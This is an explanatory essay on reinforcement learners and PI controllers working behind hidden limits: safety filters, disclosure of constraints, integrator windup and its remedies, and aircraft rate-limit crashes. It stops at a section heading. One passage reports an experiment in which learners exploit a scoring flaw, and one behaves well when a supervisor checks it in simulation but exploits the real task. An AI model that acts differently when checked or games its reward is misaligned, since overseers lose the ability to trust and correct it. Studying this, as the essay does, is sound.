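# What happens when a learner is optimized against guardrails it cannot see

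## How a constraint can be hidden from a learner, and what "pressure" would mean

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Engineers often cannot let it try everything, because a robot arm, for example, might break itself or hit someone. So they put a limit between the program's choices and the motors, which trims, swaps or blocks some of those choices. In many set-ups nobody gives the program the rule behind the limit, so when the limit changes or blocks a choice, the program has only the resulting score to learn from.

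Similar arrangements exist outside robotics. Drivers adapt to police patrols whose timetable is secret, and companies can train language models against scoring rules that the models never see. Each case has a learner, meaning any system that adjusts its behaviour from feedback, and a constraint, meaning a limit that something outside the learner enforces on its actions. The constraint is hidden when the learner does not have access to the rule, even if the rule affects it.

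Control engineers have long dealt with a fault called windup, in which a controller that gets no signal that its valve or motor has reached its limit can keep building up a demand that has no effect. A learner behind a hidden constraint may build up something comparable, which we could call "pressure", but nobody can measure it without first defining what to count.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

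Take a new delivery driver who earns a fixed sum for each parcel. The state is the situation at a given moment: the street, the traffic, the parcels still in the van. An action is a choice the driver makes in that state, such as a speed. The reward is the number that follows, here the money for a parcel. The policy is the rule by which the driver picks an action in each state, and the return is the total reward over the shift. The aim, as Murphy (2024) defines it in *Reinforcement Learning*, is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Most methods count later rewards for a little less:

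$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

Many methods also learn a value estimate, a prediction of the return that would follow from taking a given action in a given state.

An on-policy method learns from actions that its current policy chose, while an off-policy method can learn from actions from any source, such as an older policy or a human demonstrator. According to *Learning to Act*, a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, the on-policy algorithm Sarsa learns the value of the policy it is carrying out, and the off-policy algorithm Q-learning learns the value of the best policy.

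An override happens when something replaces the action the learner chose (the requested action) with a different one that takes effect (the executed action). The difference between the two actions is the request gap. An on-policy method that treats the executed action as the learner's choice makes a false assumption, because that action did not come from the learner's policy.

### Six ways to enforce a limit

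Suppose the delivery company wants its vans to keep to 50 km/h on a certain street, and the driver presses the pedal for 80.

| Method | What happens | Request gap |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | The van holds 50. | 30 km/h |
| Replacement | The van drops to a fixed fallback speed of 30. | 50 km/h |
| Projection | On a bend, where the safe speed depends on the steering angle, the van takes the permitted pair of speed and angle nearest to the driver's. | The distance between the two pairs |
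| Masking | The pedal has no travel beyond 50, so the driver cannot ask for 80. | None |
| Penalty | The van does 80 and the company docks the driver's pay. | None |
| Ending the episode | The engine cuts out and the shift is over. | 80 km/h |

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sorted 47 published works into replacement, projection and masking. Replacement need not take any account of the request: the substitute is typically a random safe action or the output of a backup controller. Projection stays as close to the request as the rule permits:

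$$a^{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{\tilde a}\ \lVert \tilde a - a^{\text{req}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{over all } \tilde a \text{ that are safe in the present state}$$

For a single number with an upper limit, this is the same as clipping. Safety filters are programs that check each request and use replacement or projection to change any that would lead to an unsafe state. Masking acts earlier, on the probabilities. If the driver's policy gives a 50% chance to 80 km/h, 30% to 50 km/h and 20% to 40 km/h, the mask removes 80 km/h and rescales the other two probabilities to 60% and 40%.

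Neither the masked driver nor the fined driver ever shows a request gap (last column of the table), because the masked driver cannot ask for 80 and the fined driver really does drive at 80. Anyone who measures only the gap will conclude that neither van has a problem.

A constraint can also depend on more than the learner's current action. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, write the general case as $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ takes effect in state $s$ given the learner's whole policy $\pi$. This covers a supervisor who checks how the learner would behave in other states before letting it proceed, as if the company withheld the keys from any driver who speeds in the simulator.

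### Five levels of disclosure

Disclosure means giving the learner information about the constraint. For the driver behind the speed limiter it could go as far as any of these:

1. No signal beyond the outcome. Someone has taped over the speedometer, and the parcels simply arrive no faster.
2. A penalty. Money disappears from the driver's pay, without explanation.
3. The fact of an override. A light comes on whenever the limiter acts.
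4. The executed action. The speedometer works, and it reads 50.
5. The full rule. A notice in the cab gives the limit for that street, with or without the reason (there is a school).

Krasowski and colleagues list four options for what goes into a program's training record. The record can pair the requested action with the reward the executed action earned. It can do the same but subtract a penalty at each override. It can store the executed action instead of the request, or it can store both the penalised request and the executed action. None of the four includes the rule itself. Krasowski and colleagues leave open whether a masked learner would benefit from information about how far the mask has shrunk its choices.

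The levels are not strictly ordered. A fixed penalty at every override gives the learner about the same information as the warning light, if the learner can separate the penalty from ordinary reward, which is difficult when both arrive as one number. A penalty that grows with the gap between the requested and executed actions gives it more. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) gives the common form, $w\lVert a^{\text{req}} - a^{\text{exec}} \rVert^2$, where $w$ is an adjustable weight. This penalty shrinks as the request nears the limit, so the learner can tell which way to move.

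More information does not always help the learner. Krasowski and colleagues trained five algorithms, ten runs each, to stabilize a simulated quadrotor. On average, penalizing each override gave the highest return and the fewest interventions. Storing the executed action helped under projection but hurt under replacement, and the harm was prominent in PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm. This fits the false premise described above, because replacement can move the action far from anything the policy would have chosen. The task is small, though, and the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

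### What a learner can work out for itself

Even the driver with the taped-over speedometer can learn something about the limit. Pressing harder brings in no more parcels, and by easing off until deliveries slow down, the driver could find roughly where the limit lies. Langlois and Everitt make the formal point that an algorithm that never observes the constraint can still learn a policy that depends on it, because the constraint shapes the experience from which the algorithm learns. How hidden a constraint is therefore depends on how much can be inferred about it from the outcomes, and on whether the learning method uses that information.

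Outcomes can reveal little about a hidden limit. If a filter caps speed at 50 km/h, requests for 60, 80 and 120 all produce 50 and earn the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues use the term action aliasing for cases where many refused requests lead to the same executed action, next state and reward. An accurate value estimate is then flat beyond the limit, so a method that improves its policy by following the estimate's slope has nothing to guide it back. In a simplified quadrotor example, they updated a policy 50 times against a learned value estimate. Its requests never entered the safe set, and even after projection they would have missed the best safe action. An imperfect estimate may keep some slope, so this problem is not inevitable. In their full training runs, learners that treated the filter as part of an unknown environment showed no failure to converge.

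### Signs one could measure

Pressure, if it exists, ought to show up in at least one of six ways.

The first is a growing request gap. The driver asks for 60 in the first week, 80 in the second and 120 in the third, while the van does 50 throughout. The trend matters because a steady gap of 10 may just be habit. Even a growing gap can have a mundane explanation, since under action aliasing, requests above the limit can drift upwards simply because nothing brings them back.

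Repeated refused requests are easier to count. For replacement and projection, Krasowski and colleagues use the intervention rate, the share of steps in an episode at which the filter changed the action. A learner that explores at random will sometimes run into the limit, so the important measure is how high the rate stays after many refusals. Masking produces no refusals, so they had to use a different measure based on the size of the permitted set. Rates for masked and filtered learners are therefore not directly comparable.

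Oscillation means that requests or executed actions swing back and forth. A van oscillates if it repeatedly speeds up to the limit and drops to the fallback speed, and this can be measured in reversals per minute. Chattering is rapid switching that happens when a learner keeps requesting actions that a filter blocks.

Lost return should be measured against the best policy that respects the constraint. A 50 km/h limit reduces the number of parcels every driver can deliver, including one who knows the rule and keeps to it perfectly, so only the loss beyond that could be a sign of pressure. Slow recovery is measured by the time between the constraint lifting and the learner's requests suiting the new conditions. For example, if the driver is still pressing the pedal to the floor when the van turns onto the open road, the van lurches forward, and recovery lasts until the driver adjusts.

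The last sign is a shift to near substitutes. The driver who cannot speed starts rolling through stop signs, or leaves parcels on the step without waiting for a signature. This is probably the hardest of the six signs to measure, because someone has to decide beforehand which permitted actions count as near, and because a move to the next-best permitted action is often what the constraint was meant to produce.

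These signs can occur separately, as a small experiment by Langlois and Everitt illustrates. A learner chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and in either it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the scoring. Honest completion earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. When the learner enters the real task, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real run and the learner receives −3. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, and each one settled on the same policy in all of its runs.

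Q-learning chose the real task and tried to exploit it, and the supervisor repeatedly stopped it. Its forecasts assume that its preferred action will always take effect, so the refusals never counted against the request. The result was repeated refusals and lost return, but no substitute behavior. A variant of Sarsa, which bases its forecasts on the actions that actually take effect, switched to the simulation and exploited the flaw there for a reward of 1. This substitute was worse than doing the real task honestly, which would have earned 2. The third method, an evolution strategy, varies whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward. It behaved well in simulation, exploited the real task and earned 3, the highest possible return. By then the supervisor had nothing to refuse, yet the constraint had failed completely. The absence of refusals, lost return and substitute behavior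 is therefore poor evidence that a guardrail works.

None of the signs implies frustration or intent. A heating controller with a stuck valve can show a growing request gap, but nobody thinks it is frustrated. Langlois and Everitt use the term "adversarial incentives", which they define with influence diagrams, graphs of what depends on what in a decision problem. Roughly, a learning algorithm has such an incentive if its objective favours policies that avoid or weaken the modification of its actions. The term describes an optimization problem and would also apply to a procedure with no inner life. A human driver may be frustrated, but establishing that requires evidence about the driver's state of mind, and a log of pedal positions does not provide it.

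Experiments are still needed to show which of these signs appear, in which learners, and whether telling the learner about the limit reduces them. The cleanest test keeps the learner, the task and the limit the same and changes only what the learner knows. Otherwise, a fall in refused requests might come from a looser limit or an easier task.

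## A controller that does not know its actuator is at its limit

Control engineers can run that kind of test on paper by changing only the information about the limit that reaches the controller and calculating what the machine does. They usually study the proportional-integral (PI) controller or the PID controller, which adds a third term for how fast the error is changing. *Anti-Windup in PID Control* (Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues, 2026) describes PID as the most widely used control strategy in industry.

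### How a PI controller works

A car's cruise control, for example, subtracts the car's speed from the target speed to get the error. A purely proportional controller opens the throttle in proportion to that error. This leaves the car slightly slow on a hill, because climbing takes extra throttle and the controller supplies extra throttle only while there is an error. An integral term fixes this by adding up the error over time. As long as the car is too slow, the sum keeps growing and the throttle keeps opening, until the error is gone.

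$$v = K e + I, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{K}{T_i}\, e$$

Here $e$ is the error, $v$ is the requested action and $I$ is the integral. The gain $K$ sets how strongly the controller reacts, and a shorter integral time $T_i$ makes the integral build up faster. The integral is the controller's only memory, and it is useful only if requesting more action produces more action.

An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, carries out the controller's request $v$, and every actuator has limits. The executed action is $u = \text{sat}(v)$, which equals $v$ inside the limits and the nearest limit outside them. Once the actuator is saturated, a larger request does not change the action. The error persists, and the integral keeps growing as it adds up that error, which is called windup.

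### A worked example

Suppose a motor moves a carriage along a rail. The controller requests a speed, the motor can manage at most 0.1 metres per second in either direction, and the target is 1 metre away. Take $K = 1$ and $T_i = 10$ seconds. With $y$ for the carriage's position:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = u = \text{sat}(v), \qquad |u| \le 0.1, \qquad e = 1 - y$$

At the start the error is 1, so the controller requests 1 metre per second and the motor delivers 0.1. While the motor is at its limit the carriage's position is $0.1t$, which gives

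$$I = \frac{1}{10}\int_0^t (1 - 0.1s)\,ds = 0.1t - 0.005t^2$$

$$v = (1 - 0.1t) + (0.1t - 0.005t^2) = 1 - 0.005t^2$$

| Time (s) | Position | Error | Integral | Request | Request gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.775 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 13.4 | 1.34 | −0.34 | 0.44 | 0.1 | 0 |

After 10 seconds the carriage is at its target, but the integral has reached 0.5 and the controller is still requesting five times the motor's top speed, so the carriage overshoots. The error then becomes negative and the integral starts to shrink, but the motor stays at its limit until the request falls to 0.1, at $t = \sqrt{180} \approx 13.4$ seconds. The carriage peaks at 1.39 metres and then moves slowly back. It stays within 10 centimetres of the target only after about 28 seconds.

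Most of the 39-centimetre overshoot comes from the combination of a motor limit and an integral that does not account for it. With an unlimited motor, the same controller would have overshot by 7 centimetres. A motor that ran at 0.1 for 10 seconds and then stopped would have arrived with no overshoot.

The request gap shrinks the whole time, from 0.9 to zero, while the integral builds up the overshoot. Anyone who took a growing gap as the sign of pressure would have concluded that things were improving.

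The gap does grow when the target is out of reach. Suppose something jams the carriage at the start for a minute. The error stays at 1, so the request is $1 + 0.1t$ and reaches 7 by the end of the minute. When the carriage comes free, it runs at full speed for 37 seconds and gets to 3.7 metres before the request falls back inside the limits. Caparroz and colleagues simulate a milder version, in which a controller first gets a target its actuator cannot reach and then one it can. The leftover integral keeps the output away from the second target for a long time.

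So the harm can arrive after the obstacle has gone, and it depends on how long the obstacle lasted.

### Conditional integration, back-calculation and conditioning

Some of the earliest controllers avoided windup because the motor that drove the valve was also the integrator, and integration stopped when the valve did. Makers of later analog controllers invented fixes and often kept them as trade secrets. Lozier published an analysis of saturating servo systems in 1956. Engineers ran into windup again when they moved controllers onto computers. *Integrator Windup and How to Avoid It* (Åström and Rundqwist, 1989) reviews the simple remedies.

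The simplest is conditional integration, which stops the sum while the actuator is saturated:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{K}{T_i}\, e & \text{if } v = u \\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This requires knowing only whether the actuator is at its limit. In the carriage example, the integral stays at zero for the first 9 seconds, so the request equals the error. The motor comes off its limit at 0.9 metres, and the carriage overshoots by 7 millimetres.

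In the one-bit version, if the integral is already large when the freeze begins, the request can stay beyond the limit indefinitely, because nothing brings the integral down. The usual fix is to block only updates that would push the request further past the limit. The controller then needs a signal indicating which limit the actuator has hit.

Back-calculation uses the size of the gap as well. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) credits it to Fertik and Ross, who published it in 1967. It adds a term to the integral:

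$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{K}{T_i}\, e + \frac{1}{T_t}(u - v)$$

Inside the limits, $u - v$ is zero and the controller works as usual. At a limit, the term pulls the integral back towards a value that matches what the actuator is doing, at a speed set by the tracking time $T_t$. The method is still in everyday use. *Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation* (2026) applies it to an underwater vehicle and calls the gap between the requested and actual input the "control deficiency".

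With a tracking time of 1 second, the carriage's request while the motor is at its limit becomes

$$v = 0.11 - 0.01t + 0.89e^{-t}$$

This falls to 0.1 after 3.6 seconds, when the carriage has covered only 36 centimetres. By then the integral is −0.54, which holds the carriage back for the rest of the trip. The carriage does not overshoot, but it takes about 20 seconds to get within 10 centimetres of the target.

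Back-calculation works best in the jam. While the carriage is stuck, the request settles at 0.2, a little above the limit, and stays there whether the jam lasts ten seconds or an hour. When the carriage comes free, the request returns inside the limits after about 2 seconds, and there is no overshoot afterward.

The third remedy is the conditioning technique, which Hanus developed and which Hanus, Kinnaert and Henrotte set out in 1987. It starts from the question of which target would have produced the action that the actuator delivered. For a PI controller with target $r$, this "realizable reference" is

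$$r^{\text{real}} = r + \frac{u - v}{K}$$

At the start of the carriage's trip it is $1 + (0.1 - 1)/1 = 0.1$. A target of 10 centimetres would have led to a request of 0.1, which the motor can deliver, so the controller updates its integral as if that had been the target:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{K}{T_i}(r^{\text{real}} - y) = \frac{K}{T_i}\, e + \frac{1}{T_i}(u - v)$$

For a PI controller, conditioning is back-calculation with a tracking time equal to the integral time. In *Anti-windup, bumpless, and conditioned transfer techniques for PID controllers*, Peng, Vrancic and Hanus (1996) found conditioning the most suitable method for usual applications, except when the limits are very restrictive. For those cases, they proposed a version with an adjustable parameter.

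Here is how the remedies compare on the carriage, next to the fastest trip the motor allows:

| Method | Motor leaves its limit | Peak position | Within 10 cm for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 13.4 s | 1.39 m | 28 s |
| Conditional integration | 9.0 s | 1.01 m | 9 s |
| Conditioning (tracking time 10 s) | 9.6 s | 1.05 m | 9 s |
| Back-calculation (tracking time 1 s) | 3.6 s | 1.00 m | 20 s |
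| Fastest possible | 10.0 s | 1.00 m | 9 s |

Of the three remedies, conditional integration uses the least information and comes closest to the best trip. The slowest remedy receives the full size of the gap and overreacts to it. More detail about an override did not guarantee a better result, as was also the case with the quadrotor of Krasowski and colleagues.

That ranking holds only for this carriage. Caparroz and colleagues simulated a range of machines that respond to requests after a delay, and found no method that was best in every case. For machines with a short delay and an aggressive controller, setting the tracking time equal to the integral time gave the smallest total error after a change of target. Resetting the integral instantly did up to 65% worse. When the target was out of reach, a wrong choice could do 15 times worse than the best one. For recovery from an outside disturbance,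 the ideal tracking time was always shorter than the integral time, and the instant reset was close to ideal when saturation was mild.

### Controllers with more memory than one integral

Many controllers carry a running estimate of things nobody measures directly, such as the speed of a machine that has only a position sensor. The part that does this is an observer, a model of the machine that runs alongside the real one and corrects itself from the measurements. With $\hat{x}$ for the estimated state:

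$$\frac{d\hat{x}}{dt} = A\hat{x} + B\,\text{sat}(v) + H(y - C\hat{x})$$

$A$ describes how the machine moves by itself, and $B$ describes how it responds to an action. $C\hat{x}$ is the measurement predicted from the estimate $\hat{x}$, and $H$ sets how strongly an error in that prediction changes the estimate.

The observer's input matters because the model keeps pace with the real carriage only if it receives the executed action, $\text{sat}(v)$. If the engineer feeds it the requested action $v$ instead, the modelled carriage starts off at 1 metre per second while the real one moves at 0.1, and the estimate runs ahead of the real carriage.

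Lecture notes from Stockholm's technical university, KTH's *EL2620 Nonlinear Control* (2010), apply the same trick to linear controllers in general, whatever their memory $x_c$ contains:

$$\frac{dx_c}{dt} = F x_c + G y + H(u - v)$$

The last term is zero when the actuator does what the controller requests, so it doesn't affect normal operation. During saturation, it uses the gap between the requested and actual output to correct every part of the controller's memory. Any stored quantity updated as if the request took effect can drift away from what happened, so windup is not limited to integrals.

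### A sensor on the actuator or a model of it

All of these remedies need the executed action $u$. The engineer can measure it with a sensor on the actuator, or build a model of the actuator's limits into the controller and use that to compute $u$. *Lecture 7*, from Lund's engineering faculty (LTH), diagrams back-calculation both ways and points out that an observer needs the model if $\text{sat}(v)$ is not measurable.

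In terms of disclosure these are different things. The sensor reports the executed action, and the model contains the rule.

A model of the motor's limit can also fail where a sensor would not. Suppose the carriage's motor could do 1 metre per second when it was new, wear has cut this to 0.1, and nobody has updated the model. The controller never requests more than 1, so the model computes a gap of zero and the correction never switches on. The carriage overshoots to 1.39 metres, as it would with no anti-windup at all. A sensor would have detected the gap at once. A model that sets the limit too low can instead make the controller give up speed that the motor could deliver.

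Hanus and Bogaerts (2001) recommend always including the sensor version because nobody can foresee every way an actuator's output may differ from what it was commanded to produce. The sensor version requires no advance knowledge of the limit. Engineers who know something about the limit can also add a "feedforward" design, which uses that knowledge to act in advance.

This seems right, and the reason carries over to other guardrails that change. A stated rule can go out of date, but a report of what took effect stays accurate for the event it describes. The report gives no advance warning, though, so a controller that works from the gap alone has to hit the limit before it gets any information about it.

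### Building the limit in, or adding a correction afterwards

*Anti-windup design* (Tarbouriech and Turner, 2009) describes two approaches to actuator limits. One is to build the limit into the controller from the start, so that a single design handles both performance and saturation. Model predictive control is a common example. At each step, a computer plans a sequence of future actions and considers only those the actuator can carry out. The controller can then slow down or change course before the actuator reaches its limit. However, the engineer has to know the limit, and the design can be harder to tune and more cautious than necessary.

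The other approach is to design the controller as if the actuator had no limit, then add a compensator that does nothing until the actuator's output differs from the controller's command. The technical report *A Unified Framework for the Study of Anti-Windup Designs* (1993) made this an explicit two-step procedure and showed that all known linear, time-invariant schemes were special cases of it. Engineers like the approach because they can keep a controller that already works.

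The compensator feeds back the difference between the commanded and actual output to the controller, using a back-calculation formula that does not contain the limit of 0.1. With a sensor on the motor, the same formula would work for a limit of 0.3, or for one that changed halfway along the rail.

Some compensators go further and hide the limit's effects from the controller. *A tutorial on modern anti-windup design* (Galeani, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2009) describes two families of compensator. Direct linear anti-windup, a relative of back-calculation, uses the gap to correct the controller. Model recovery anti-windup uses a model of the machine to calculate how much the gap has altered the machine's output, and removes that change from the signal before it reaches the controller. The controller therefore receives the output that the machine would have had with no limit, so its memory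 does not wind up. A separate correction steers the real machine back towards the simulated one.

This case matters for the question of disclosure because hiding the limit more thoroughly prevents windup. The problem in the carriage example arose because the limit was only partly hidden, so its effects reached the controller without any information about their cause.

Some designs mix the two philosophies. *Integrator Anti-Windup Design for Servo-Controllers with Position Constraints* (Lavretsky, 2025) keeps an ordinary controller but builds the known limits into its integrator. It uses a control barrier function, a condition that caps how fast the request can approach a limit and lowers that cap as the remaining distance shrinks. The integrator then gets the smallest correction that satisfies the condition.

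Lavretsky simulated an aircraft's pitch control with the elevator (the tail surface that tilts the nose) limited to 10 degrees either way. Without the correction, the aircraft responded so late that Lavretsky calls the delay "totally unacceptable" for a real flight. With the correction, the delay was the same as it had been without a limit, but the limited elevator still kept the aircraft from following the full command. The evidence is from simulation only, and the method requires an aircraft that is stable without its controller. Limits on how fast such surfaces can move also cause problems, including for human pilots.

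### What anti-windup cannot do

A tracking time that is too short creates a new fault. Suppose the integral has settled at the right value, and a burst of sensor noise then pushes the request 0.5 beyond the limit for a tenth of a second. With a tracking time of 10 seconds, the integral loses a negligible 0.005. With a tracking time of 0.1 seconds, it loses about 0.3 and has to build up again. The Lund notes call this an accidental reset. A tracking time that is too long does little to prevent windup, so the engineer has to find a value in between.

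Anti-windup also cannot remove problems caused by the limit itself, though it is easily blamed for them. Critics have called the conditioning technique "short-sighted" because it can leave a large overshoot when a machine hits first its upper limit and then its lower one. In 2024, Vrančić, Huba and colleagues tested this criticism in *Discussion on the short sightedness phenomenon of the conditioning technique*. They compared a PI controller that used conditioning with a purely proportional controller that behaved almost identically when there were no limits. A proportional controller has no memory, so it cannot wind up. When they imposed the two limits on both controllers, the overshoots were practically the same, so windup was not the cause. They suggest gentler gains or a smoother target instead.

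The same method would be useful for learners. If a learner behind a guardrail oscillates or loses return, we could compare it with a memoryless policy that behaves the same without the guardrail. The difference would show how much of the oscillation or lost return comes from what the learner has accumulated.

The hardest limit concerns machines that run away if left alone. Take a machine whose state grows in proportion to itself, with a limited actuator to hold it back:

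$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x + u, \qquad |u| \le 0.1$$

If $x$ is 0.05, the actuator can push it back to zero. If $x$ is 0.2, the state grows at 0.2 per second and the actuator can subtract at most 0.1, so $x$ rises whatever the controller requests, with or without anti-windup. Galeani, Teel and Zaccarian (2007), in *Constructive nonlinear anti-windup design for exponentially unstable linear plants*, therefore aim for a large safe operating region, and note that it is "necessarily bounded" in the unstable directions. Beyond that boundary, the controller would fail even if it had the full rule, the gap and a perfect model, because no permitted action would work.

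### From remedies to forms of disclosure

Each remedy gives a controller some information about its limit, so each corresponds to a way of telling a learner about its guardrails. The controller and the learner often get exactly the same kind of information, but they usually respond to it differently. In a PI controller, an engineer has already decided how the gap between commanded and actual output will affect the integral, while a learner has to discover a use for the information or rely on a training algorithm that includes one.

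The mathematics also applies to the many learners trained by gradient steps. They store a number and repeatedly add a small change in the direction that improves the score, which is a form of integration. If something clips the number when it takes effect but leaves the stored copy alone, the stored copy can wind up as the carriage's integral did. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) describes a rigorous version of this link. As the correction for the gap between the stored and clipped values gets stronger, a system with anti-windup approaches a projected gradient flow, which follows the slope but never leaves the permitted set.

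While $u$ sits at its limit, the penalty that Markgraf and colleagues describe, $w(v - u)^2$ for a single action, has slope $2w(v - u)$. A learner that adjusts its request by following this slope downhill makes the same correction as back-calculation with $1/T_t = 2w$. For a reinforcement learning agent, back-calculation is a good analogy but not an exact match, because the agent typically receives the penalty as part of a single score and has to estimate the slope from experience. If its policy is a neural network, a correction in one state also changes its requests in others.

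Researchers have already applied some of these remedies in machine learning. The closest case is *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021), which describes windup in the average action of a neural-network policy and adds a correction based on the gap. *SPPID* (2026) and *BCPPO* (2026) apply anti-windup to the weight of a penalty, the first with a form of back-calculation and the second with conditional integration. In both, the quantity that could wind up is part of the mechanism that enforces the constraint, not part of the learner's requests. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* instead uses reinforcement learning to tune a controller that has back-calculation built in.

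In the table, "exact" means that the learner gets the same information as the controller, or, where the table says so, the same correction.

| Remedy | What reaches the controller | Form of disclosure to a learner | Exact or analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The machine's output | The outcome alone | Exact |
| Conditional integration | Whether the actuator is at a limit, and in some versions which one | The fact of an override | Exact as information; freezing the integral is only analogous to skipping a training update |
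| Back-calculation with a sensor | The executed action | The executed action, or a penalty that grows with the gap | Exact, including the correction, for a single request adjusted by gradient steps; analogy for a neural-network policy |
| Conditioning | The executed action, converted into a realizable target | The executed action, with a goal that would have led to it | Analogy, since many learners have no target to adjust |
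| Observer fed the executed action | The executed action | A training record that stores the executed action | Exact for a learner that trains a model of its surroundings; analogy for one that only adjusts its policy |
| Model of the actuator in the controller | A copy of the limit | The full rule | Exact if the learner can compute the rule's effect on each request; analogy for a written rule that it has to interpret |
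| Limit built in from the start | The limit, throughout the design | The full rule from the first day of training | Analogy, since the engineer works out the response and a learner has to find it |
| Model recovery | The output the machine would have had without a limit | None: the learner gets the outcome its request would have had | Analogy |

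## Pilots flying aircraft whose control surfaces had reached their speed limit

A pilot trying to hold an aircraft's nose level does much the same job as the controller on the rail, but can also learn and can drop a strategy that isn't working. Even so, three fighters crashed between 1989 and 1993 after experienced test pilots and their control systems got out of sync.

All three were fly-by-wire aircraft. The stick sends an electrical signal to a computer, which commands the hydraulic actuators that move the control surfaces on the wings and tail.

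### A limit on speed

A control surface is limited in how far it can turn and how fast. Suppose a tail surface can turn at most 60 degrees per second. It keeps up if the pilot asks for 20 degrees gradually, but if the pilot asks for all 20 at once, it takes a third of a second to get there.

The trouble starts when the pilot moves the stick back and forth. If the request is a sine wave $A\sin\omega t$, the tail would need a top speed of $A\omega$ to follow it. When that is well above the limit $R$, the tail moves at full speed until it meets the request coming back the other way, and only then reverses. Its path becomes a triangle wave, as the National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) shows. In a quarter of a cycle the tail covers $\pi R/2\omega$, and it lags behind the request by an angle of

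$$\varphi = \arccos\left(\frac{\pi R}{2A\omega}\right)$$

This formula holds once $A\omega$ exceeds about 1.9 times the limit. Below that, the tail follows the request for part of each cycle. Here are the results for a limit of 60 degrees per second and a cycle of 1.5 seconds:

| Requested swing | Executed swing | Delay at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| ±10° | ±10° | 0 |
| ±20° | ±20° | under 0.01 s |
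| ±25° | ±22.4° | 0.11 s |
| ±30° | ±22.5° | 0.17 s |
| ±45° | ±22.5° | 0.25 s |

Increasing the request by a quarter, from 20 to 25 degrees, raises the delay from almost nothing to a tenth of a second. Beyond that, larger requests lengthen the delay without producing any more movement. The van driver does no harm by pressing harder against a speed limiter, but the pilot who asks for more delays every later correction.

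A pilot steadies a swinging nose by pushing against its motion, but a push that arrives half a cycle late adds to the swing because the nose is already moving the other way. In normal flight, human reactions and the aircraft's inertia use up much of that half cycle. Engineers call the remainder the phase margin. *Phase compensation of rate limiters in unstable aircraft* (Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson, 1996) gives 45 degrees, or an eighth of a cycle, as typical for a modern unstable fighter. In the example above, a requested swing of about 32 degrees would add that much lag.

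The result is a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections keep the aircraft oscillating. The National Research Council prefers the term "pilot-involved" because most severe cases come from faults in the aircraft's design.

Its onset can be very sudden. In one series of tests, engineers cut the maximum speed at which an F-14's tail surfaces could move from 35 to 10 degrees per second and had the pilot slowly approach a tanker's refuelling basket. The aircraft handled well until about 5 feet away, so the gradual approach gave no warning of the danger. On contact, the aircraft swung so violently that it ended up above the tanker's fin, banked at 90 degrees. Recordings from a later flight with a similar outcome showed that the pilot's inputs had tripled in the last seconds, when the pilot stopped following the tanker and began aiming at the basket.

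Pilots of some older aircraft could feel this limit. When the hydraulic valve hit its stop, the stick stiffened, and the pilot could seldom command a position more than about 2 degrees ahead of the surface's actual position. A fly-by-wire stick has no physical connection to the actuator, so designers have to add any such resistance.

### The YF-22 at Edwards Air Force Base

On 25 April 1992 Thomas Morgenfeld, a Lockheed test pilot, flew a YF-22 prototype low over the runway and began to climb away. Dornheim (1992), in *Report Pinpoints Factors Leading to YF-22 Crash*, gives the Air Force investigators' account. Morgenfeld wanted a smooth, shallow climb and raised the landing gear while briefly holding the stick fully forward.

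Raising the gear changed the control laws, the formulas that turn stick movements into commands. Because the system that swivels the engine nozzles was on, full forward stick now commanded a nose-down rotation of 10.5 degrees per second, four times the previous rate. Software meant to smooth the changeover also added a nose-up bias. When Morgenfeld released the stick, the nose rose unexpectedly. Morgenfeld pushed fully forward again, the tail reached its speed limit of 60 degrees per second, and the aircraft began to pitch up and down 40 feet above the ground. It hit the runway after four or five oscillations and slid 8,000 feet. Morgenfeld survived.

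Morgenfeld felt "a little bit of a bob" and then a violent plunge, and thought something had broken. There were no warning lights. The only difference Morgenfeld could think of from the previous pass was the afterburner, so Morgenfeld switched it off. This was a sensible test, but the afterburner was not the cause. Days later, Morgenfeld was surprised by how much forward stick the recordings showed.

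The investigators found no malfunction. Early in the oscillation, the delays around the loop from pilot to tail to nose and back added up to 0.55 seconds, exactly half of a 1.1-second cycle. The speed limit then added about 0.3 seconds. The investigators concluded that Morgenfeld could have recovered only by getting out of the loop. In a simulator, the swings occurred when pilots aggressively chased a target angle and died away quickly when the pilot let go of the stick, but according to the National Research Council, nobody managed to recreate the accident itself.

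It is hard to say how much of this the speed limit caused. Mitchell, Kish and Seo point out in *A flight investigation of pilot-induced oscillation due to rate limiting* that many aircraft seem to have been prone to oscillation before they reached the limit. The YF-22's early delays fit that description, and its abrupt change in sensitivity was also hidden from the pilot.

A written rule could have prevented the crash. The flight test card called for the swivelling nozzles to be off for landing. The control engineers wanted them off at low altitude for "flight control reasons" but had issued no operating limit. The two lead test engineers did not know this reason, thought the instruction was a leftover precaution against nozzle failure, and would have dropped it if asked. Some people on the programme did not know about the instruction.

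### The Gripen in 1989 and 1993

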